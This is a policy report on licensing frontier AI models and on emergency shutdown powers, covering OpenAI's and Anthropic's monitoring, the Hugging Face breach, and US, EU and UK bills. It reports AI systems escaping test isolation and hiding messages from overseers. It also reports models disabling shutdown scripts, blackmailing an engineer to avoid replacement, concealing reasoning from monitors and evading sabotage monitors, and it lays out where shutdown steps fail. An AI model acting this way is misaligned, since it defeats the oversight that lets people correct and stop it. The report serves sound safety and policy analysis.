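Some developers support requiring government permission to put a model into service, at least in principle. In an essay on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his outline for legislation on 30 November proposed the power to block unsafe models, risk assessments before training or internal deployment, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

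Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched this. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company circulated in October would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

Prior approval helps only if evaluators can recognise danger in time, and they are best at recognising specific skills. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in Windows. An evaluator who sees that has good reason to restrict the model, even without understanding how the model works.

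It is much harder to establish that a model is safe. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that adequate tests don't yet exist and that nobody can say how much testing is enough. It favours licensing private verifiers because they would attract people and money to the problem. AI start-up founder Siméon Campos warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers might "game" the benchmarks. The models could also undermine the tests, since the employees who spoke to Axios in November said that some models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors.

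Licensing individual models is also difficult because people rarely use a model alone. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the individual model is a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. A model that passes its tests might become dangerous later, when somebody connects it to better tools. An expiring licence gives evaluators a reason to re-examine the model, but they would still have to anticipate what customers might build between reviews.

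A licence is most useful against dangers that evaluators can measure directly, such as hacking. Passing a test is weak evidence that a model poses no risk of loss of control, and officials who treat approval as a guarantee of safety could increase that risk.

### The price of waiting

Review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of delay. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer and its customers $10 million, so a 30-day review costs $300 million. If the harm is $1 billion, the amount in the FRONTIER Act's definition, the review must prevent it for at least 30% of the models it delays to break even. If the harm is $100 billion, 0.3% is enough. A 90-day review would triple both percentages.

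The dollar figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the tests can still disagree about licensing. For people who fear a catastrophe, even a small chance that the review will prevent it is enough to justify delaying every model by a month. People who expect ordinary accidents will find that delay hard to justify, especially if most of the models are harmless.

Limited release can reduce the harm from delaying a model. The strongest objection to delaying one that is good at hacking is that defenders need it before attackers get something similar. Project Glasswing gave defenders access while Anthropic worked on safeguards for wider release. But someone has to choose which defenders get access, and a company left off the list may be at a disadvantage against competitors on it.

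Long reviews are also hard to fit into developers' fast release schedules. A 90-day review of Mythos Preview might have lasted until Fable 5 was ready. But developers sometimes accept long delays voluntarily. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

### What the licensor would need

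An agency with too few evaluators would have to delay models or approve them without examining them properly. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's expertise in weapons and cybersecurity, and CAISI's existing work testing models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which critiques OpenAI's plan, notes that CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

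If the authoriser does not respond, OpenAI's plan therefore allows the model to be released (fail-open), while the MONITOR Act keeps it off the market (fail-closed). A staff shortage would lead to unexamined releases under OpenAI's plan and a queue under the MONITOR Act. The Institute observes that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

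Fair decisions are harder to secure than enough staff. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. An administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or it could hold back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Nothing in the June order would clearly prevent either, because the tests are classified and the government helps to choose the partners. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to require public disclosure, allow appeals to the courts and keep the power to override the decision.

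These safeguards would help, but a court may take months to hear an appeal, by which time the model could be obsolete. A short deadline for the government to give its reasons would probably protect a developer better. The duty to give reasons would need an exception for technical details that could help attackers.

### When anyone can download the weights

A licence for a model on the developer's servers can expire, but a licence to publish a model's weights can only control whether they are released. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and they will keep working. Officials could still fine the developer or order websites to remove the file.

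A developer that releases a model's weights also loses its other controls over how the model is used. Safeguards like Fable 5's work because requests pass through Anthropic's software, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave such software out. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. An evaluator therefore has to judge the most dangerous version that anyone could make from the weights, including with tools that don't exist yet. If that standard is too strict, it keeps useful models from people who would never misuse them.

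A licensing law could require developers to offer a model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights. Officials would learn how people misuse the model while they could still withdraw permission, and defenders would have time to repair the security flaws it finds. Officials would still have to decide after that period whether to allow publication, which cannot be reversed. Distributing the weights in encrypted form avoids this problem, but the model is then no longer open-weight.

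A national licence also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model. When Fable 5 went offline in June, companies hurried to replace it with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. US officials could forbid American cloud companies to host an unlicensed model, which would limit its use by large businesses, but they would have much more trouble finding a private copy.

Some people value open weights because a government that can't withdraw a model also can't threaten its critics with withdrawal. Stolen weights are just as hard to recall but don't offer the public this benefit. So even under the strictest licensing law, the authoriser can revoke permission effectively only while the developer keeps its weights secure.

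## Where a running AI system can be shut down

When an authoriser withdraws permission for a running model, someone still has to shut it down. This is simple for a chatbot on the developer's own servers. It is harder if the model runs on another company's machines, or if it works as an agent, using software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may have opened accounts or started other programs, and these can stay active after the model stops.

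"The kill switch" refers to many different controls. Feldgoise and colleagues sort them into levels, from the chips and buildings that a system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Most levels allow both narrow and broad action. For example, a network operator can block one internet address or cut the links between many addresses, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the entire site. Broader action usually disrupts more people who have nothing to do with the incident.

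If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the provider can restrict that customer's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge may require several broader shutdown controls at once, and the people who hold them have to coordinate. Before ordering a shutdown, officials need to know where the activity comes from and which action would halt it with the least disruption. They also have to reach the person who can take that action, and check afterwards that it worked.

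*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for agents and physical harms. New legal powers alone would therefore do little about agents.

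### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists the possible responses in order of escalation. It puts cutting the electricity last because that is the costliest and least precise option. In the table, the deployer is the company that puts a model to use, and credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to other systems.

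| Step | Who acts | What stops | What else may stop | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer or deployer | Nothing, until someone acts on an alert | Nothing | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnecting the agent and revoking its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent's access to tools and accounts | Other software that uses the same accounts | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
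| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | The copies that the developer controls | Service to every customer of that model | Other copies run on somebody else's machines |
| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | Everything the system runs at that site | Other customers' work | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Forcing the site off the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, or the data centre's landlord | Contact with the outside world | Other users of the same connections | One missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
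| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | The site's outside electricity supply | Neighbours on the same line | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

The other steps depend on monitoring, which cannot itself stop anything. Of the steps that can, the second is the narrowest, since it can disable one agent and leave the model running for everyone else. It works only on accounts the company knows about, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests have already acquired credentials their operators didn't know about.

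At the facility, an operator who knows which machines the system is using can unplug them and leave the rest running. The operator also controls the backup generators, which could keep the site running if a utility cut its power. Disconnecting the site from the network leaves the system running but unable to communicate with anyone outside. This may suit investigators, who can examine the machines while they are still on. However, a large site often has several connections belonging to different companies, and all of them must be cut.

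Even a successful shutdown may come too late. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of, because people and other systems may already have acted on the component's output. For example, switching off an agent that has sent a fraudulent payment instruction does not recall the money.

The steps can also fail together. A capable system that wanted to avoid shutdown could deceive the people who would order it, or feed them false monitoring data so that they saw no reason to act. Colgan and colleagues argue that such a system would be trying to cause several failures at once, so officials should not treat the combination as an unlikely coincidence.

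### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system fast enough. They identify five ways an order could fail, including trouble finding the hardware, backup power on site, and legal and institutional uncertainty about who may do what. They think a court order is the realistic route if the private companies involved refuse to act.

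The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes section 202(c) of the act as giving the Department of Energy broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to the operation of the electricity system. But the section's wording is about connecting facilities and generating, delivering and transmitting electricity, in wars and emergencies. Using it to disconnect a customer because of what its computers are doing would be a new reading, and the customer could challenge it in court.

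The department has used the section to let a grid operator move data centres onto their own backup power, which frees electricity for households while the data centres keep computing. In January 2026 it authorised PJM, the largest US grid operator, to tell data centres and factories to switch on their backup generators during a cold snap, according to Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). A July order allowed PJM to do the same in hot weather as a last resort, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026). That month, grid operators told Spotlight PA (2026) that the summer's heat had not yet forced them to use such powers.

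Backup power is also the main physical obstacle to a shutdown. When grid voltage drops, batteries take over within a fraction of a second and the generators start. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon, describes a facility switching to backup power this way without losing a transaction.

On 10 July 2024, a faulty part on a high-voltage line caused six brief faults in 82 seconds, and data centres drawing about 1.5 gigawatts disconnected from the grid. About 1.26 gigawatts of that load disconnected at the third dip in voltage and stayed off the grid for hours. The data centres' controls typically count disturbances, switch to backup power after three in a minute, and stay on backup until someone reconnects the site by hand.

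In the second, larger accident, on 22 July 2026, a power line failed in northern Virginia and about 3.8 gigawatts of load moved to backup power, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). PJM called it the largest such event in its history. The region's data centres had in effect twice gone through the kind of disconnection a government might order, and their computers kept working.

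For a power cut to shut down a data centre, officials would also have to stop its backup generators or wait for their fuel to run out. An operator willing to turn off the generators could turn off the computers instead, so the government would not need the utility to cut the power. If the operator refused, somebody would have to enter the site to stop the generators.

A utility also cannot cut power only to the chips running a particular model; it has to cut off the whole building. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in the cluster described earlier draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The site then needs 14 megawatts, while a copy of a model running on eight chips uses about 11 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the total.

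A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator make new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, including data centres, reduce their demand when the grid runs short. The law left state regulators to decide when and how anyone could cut the power, The Spokesman-Review reported. A similar law for AI could specify in advance who may disconnect a site and what equipment the site must install, which would remove some of the uncertainty that Colgan and colleagues describe.

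The rest of the Texas law is poorly suited to shutting down AI systems. A grid operator can measure a shortage of electricity, but it has no way to tell whether an AI system is out of control. A data centre that switches to its own generators relieves the grid, but its AI systems can keep running. The example cluster, at 14 megawatts, would also fall well below the Texas threshold. Colgan and colleagues point out that because inference needs so few chips, the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have produced it.

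### What companies have built

Most switches that companies have built act on the first three steps of the ladder. OpenAI changed its procedures after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it has published the timings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning.

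OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, staff can stop a model because they doubt it is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous. The rule is fail-closed in that respect, and it causes some needless pauses as a result. But people still have to carry out the pause, so the activity continues if nobody responds to the alert. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human action.

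The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. At that rate, a company serving a model on 10,000 chips would need the equivalent of about 2,000 more to monitor it.

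According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors now in place would have alerted security staff over a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If so, staff would have had ample time to pause the tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied, and had tuned them for its investigation to recognise this kind of behaviour. They might be slower to detect something new.

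The monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Pachocki said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for customers that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a single conversation. The agent keeps running during the review, so it may complete a harmful action before it is stopped. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

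Anthropic has concentrated on whether automated monitors can detect sabotage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic's monitor faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It caught eight of them every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. The attacks were designed for the test, so these figures don't predict how often ordinary misbehaviour would go undetected, but they suggest that a shutdown procedure that depends on an alarm may often never start.

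The software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which acts on the second step. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is credible for credentials the product manages, but a customer would still have to find any that the agent had obtained elsewhere.

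### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

The breach began in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. The company ran several models, mainly an unreleased research model, with reduced safeguards in isolated virtual computers, most of which were meant to have no contact with each other or the internet. Some agents got around these controls by leaving each other messages on a shared internal server and reaching the internet through it. They eventually broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass their tests. According to Perez, there were roughly 1,200 agents, of which 700 took part in the attack.

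OpenAI had several chances to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who later handled the security response did not learn how significant these were.

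On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared server, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation. It removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The switch that the security team used at the second step worked on the server, but the models that had misused the server were soon running again.

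The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on about 10 July. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and reported it to the police, all without knowing whose models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face could protect its own machines and credentials but had no control over the agents. From 13 to 19 July, the agents worked on OpenAI's networks again and gained full control of a research cluster.

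OpenAI finally began stopping the tests after one of its alerts on 19 July. On 20 July, it connected the tests with the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had announced publicly on 16 July.

OpenAI could therefore have stopped the attacks by pausing the test runs. It had this power throughout but lacked the monitoring and internal rules that would have led someone to use it. Shutting down only the research model would have removed the main attacker, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data. Cutting the electricity was not a useful option for Hugging Face, which did not know which company to call or which building was involved. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, warns that a company that notices a problem in someone else's system might need hours or days to reach the right people.

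The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) summarises three incidents since April in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The incidents were found in a check of Anthropic's own tests after a breach. An outside vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access, so the simplest way to stop them was to change a network setting that the vendor controlled. Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, but that requirement alone would not make a vendor check its settings.

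### A licensed model in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the developer of a frontier model cannot shut down an agent built from it. The developer licenses the model to a mid-sized firm, which retrains it as an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased machines in a colocation data centre, a building that several companies share. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware.

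Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments described as consulting fees. It keeps creating new credentials, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It sends its owner false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Once outsiders trace the activity to the firm, the firm can stop the agent by turning off the machines it leases. If the firm refuses or cannot be reached, the data centre operator is best placed to act, because it can disconnect those machines without affecting other tenants. The operator may hesitate to cut off a paying customer at a stranger's request, and a court order would settle the matter but take time. A utility could only cut power to the whole building, where backup generators would keep both the agent and the other tenants running.

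The developer could have kept the ability to shut the model down by supplying it only in encrypted form, with the expiring keys described earlier. This arrangement would need to be in place before the firm received the weights. A regulator would like it because an outside party could shut the model down, but a hospital or utility running a licensed model might reject it for that reason.

Even after the agent was stopped, the hundreds of victims would still have to find and close the accounts it had created, since other criminals could use them. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. In this scenario the decision is easy once the facts are known, and most of the delay comes from finding the machines and getting someone to disconnect them.

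### Do models interfere with their own shutdown?

In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown, even when their instructions told them to allow it. In the worst case, this happened in 97% of runs.

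The rate depended heavily on how the researchers worded and placed the instructions, so it is hard to predict what the models would do elsewhere. The models may have been trying only to finish the task, not to keep themselves running. This distinction matters less to an operator than it may seem, because the computer stays on in both cases.

Anthropic tested for behaviour closer to self-preservation in May 2025. In a fictional office, Claude Opus 4 read emails revealing that a newer model would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

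OpenAI's 2026 evidence is more realistic, but it concerns escape from controls rather than a direct order to stop. The agents in the July incident restored their communications within days of losing them, and some persisted with tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Some agents recognised that the others were attacking real companies and refused to take part. One agent paused because it doubted it had permission, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

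After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during the same hacking exercise. Adding the instructions and control software from ChatGPT cut the rate of these attacks by more than a factor of 100. This is encouraging for products with those controls but worrying for internal tests, where developers deliberately remove some of them to see what a model can do.

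An operator should not rely on a switch that works by asking the model to stop, or that the model can reach. Pausing the program from outside or unplugging the machine doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, unless the model already controls the system that carries out the order. In July, AI agents had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before the company began to stop them.

### If a system had spread around the world

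All these switches depend on the system running somewhere identifiable. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of response, graded by severity. The mildest isolates particular systems, the next shuts down networks and denies the AI computing power, and the most severe shuts down electricity and other critical infrastructure. The most severe response would mean accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an even worse outcome.

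Gruetzemacher adds that responders would have to eliminate the system before turning anything back on, because dormant copies could otherwise start again. The shutdown might therefore have to continue long after the visible activity stopped. Preparing hospitals, food supplies and pharmaceutical supply chains for a long shutdown would reduce the harm, and might make officials more willing to order one.

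Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three last-resort options in 2025, and concluded that existing tools might not be effective against an AI system that had spread worldwide:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Covering the world would take many explosions, would cripple the services that keep people alive, and could still miss protected equipment.
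- **A global internet shutdown.** No one holds a master switch for the internet, which consists of many thousands of separately run networks. Governments would need nearly all of them to disconnect at about the same time, and would lose much of their own ability to coordinate. Copies of the AI could keep running on isolated machines.
- **Specialised AI.** Other programs could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. This would do the least damage if it worked, but the programs would have to outperform the system they were chasing, and people would have to be able to stop them afterwards.

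## Emergency shutdown powers in law

A law on AI kill switches can impose two separate duties that are often confused in public debate: keeping the ability to shut a system down, and obeying an official who orders a shutdown. A company under only the first duty decides for itself when to use its switch, while one under only the second may receive an order it can't carry out precisely. This happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told it to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it cut off everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for using it.

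### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would impose both duties.

The bill applies to companies that operate a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A covered system is one developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

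Because the compute threshold is set in dollars, the number of operations it represents depends on the price of renting chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. The 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would supply that in about 208 days and perform about 7 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. If the rental price halved, the dollar threshold would represent twice as many operations, about 1.4 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover some models even though they were no safer.

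The revenue condition could create a larger gap. Its literal wording requires the $500 million to come from the system itself in the previous year, so a new model might fall outside the law in its first year, when people know least about it. A court might instead count the revenue from a company's whole family of models. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would run the scheme through its cybersecurity agency, could also close the gap by updating the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days and every year after that.

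DHS would also have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to consider requiring milder measures too, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Moving to a backup or an earlier version would let a hospital, for example, keep using a model.

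According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out any order itself, and DHS would get no direct access to its servers. The scheme is therefore fail-open, meaning that if the company refuses, its model keeps running while the government imposes fines or goes to court.

A company that receives an emergency order must act as soon as practicable, warn affected users where it can, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report to Congress. The company must also preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did, which allows investigators to study the model and the company to restart it later.

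The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The smallest covered company earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so each day of defiance could cost it about 15 days' revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about 15% of a day's revenue, which it might be willing to pay for a short time. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably worry a large company more.

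### Must an incident have happened first?

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
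- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Events during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or other structured testing do not count.

This sets a low bar for a misbehaving model, because three of the four kinds require no harm. A coding agent that deleted a file and hid the deletion from a monitor might qualify. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown in such a case, but DHS judges what is proportionate.

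The bill makes it very hard to shut down a dangerous model that behaves as designed. If researchers discovered that a released model would help almost anyone make a pathogen, but the model concealed nothing and pursued no goal of its own, DHS could not order it offline until someone had used it to kill at least ten people. For the same reason, the bill would probably not have supported the June order against the Claude models, which concerned their hacking ability. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless cites that episode as one of two that the bill addresses.

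The other is the Hugging Face breach, which the bill might not have covered either. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during a test with a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill exempts structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. A lawyer could argue that agents attacking a real company were no longer in a test, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption still applied.

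Requiring an incident makes the power harder to abuse, because a past event leaves evidence that a court can examine, whereas an official who wants to punish a company can always predict a catastrophe. But the first serious incident may be the catastrophe. For example, a system that had spread to thousands of machines would meet the bill's definition just as shutdown was becoming impossible.

The bill requires an incident before DHS can issue an order, though some supporters describe it as if it allowed earlier action. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill does mention credible risk, but in the passage on what companies must be able to do, not the one on DHS orders.

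The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would allow officials to intervene earlier. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A legislature could also combine the two approaches by allowing an order of a few days on evidence of imminent danger, and requiring officials to prove that an incident had occurred, or that the danger remained, before extending it. This would limit the damage an official could do by acting on a bad forecast.

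The government also has to learn of an incident before it can respond. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. DHS could act sooner if it heard from victims or the press, but an emergency power should not depend on a report that can lawfully take two weeks.

### A switch that only the company controls

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would make this a legal requirement but let the company decide when to use the switch. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

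On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate would affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. Paul's objection did not defeat the bill, which could still go through the ordinary process.

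The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds exclude ordinary medical software, which partly addresses Paul's concern. They would still cover a software company that built its product on a frontier model and earned $500 million from it. That company would have to be able to stop a model that might run on someone else's servers, so it would need a contract with the developer or a way to disconnect its own product.

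Kennedy's approach makes it harder for a government to abuse the switch, and the company usually understands its system best. But a company has a reason to delay a shutdown if it would lose customers. Kennedy's bill would have made no difference in the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents. A government power to order a shutdown would have helped only if officials had known whose agents were responsible.

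### Powers in Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Once the rules for these systems apply, their human overseers must be able to bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The article does not authorise officials to use this control.

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the developer and make binding any promises the developer offers.

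The Commission can act before any incident occurs, so its trigger is much broader than the AI Kill Switch Act's. However, the procedure comes from product safety law and suits a defective product better than an AI agent that is attacking a hospital. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, although it can shorten this in urgent cases. Withdrawing a model from the market also may not stop its developer from using it internally.

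In the United Kingdom, supporters of a shutdown power have looked to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced by the government in November 2025. The bill would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister give binding directions to regulated organisations when a cyber threat endangers national security. A proposed amendment would add emergency powers aimed at AI. Such powers would apply to data centres as well as developers, which could help when the developer is abroad or does not control the copy causing harm.

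### California's change of course

California's first attempt at shutdown legislation, the Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have required developers to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" in place before they began training a covered model. A full shutdown would have covered both training and use. Cloud companies would also have needed to be able to shut down the computing power of customers large enough to train such a model. The bill would not have let any official order a shutdown in an emergency, although the state's attorney general could have gone to court.

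OpenAI, Meta and Google publicly opposed the bill, and Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, recalls complaints that its requirements were technically infeasible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his reasons was that rules based only on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. An expert report that the state published in June 2025 did not mention a kill switch. SB 53, which Newsom signed in autumn 2025, relies on disclosure and incident reports. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes a 15-day reporting deadline.

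Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with order N-9-26. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. It gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the stated proposal was at first still for a switch that companies would build.

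The agencies met the deadline and went further, recommending the emergency shutdown power described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State officials could order a model halted if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate.

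The shutdown power is meant as a backstop. It would apply when a developer cannot or will not contain its system, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. A company that has lost control of its system may be unable to obey a shutdown order. The state would then need to direct the order at a cloud company or data centre, so the law would have to cover them too.

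The recommendations also strengthen the duty to keep a shutdown switch. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would need a tested shutdown plan and an independent evaluator to check it. They would have to look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders getting into the shutdown controls. Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, and the deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to two.

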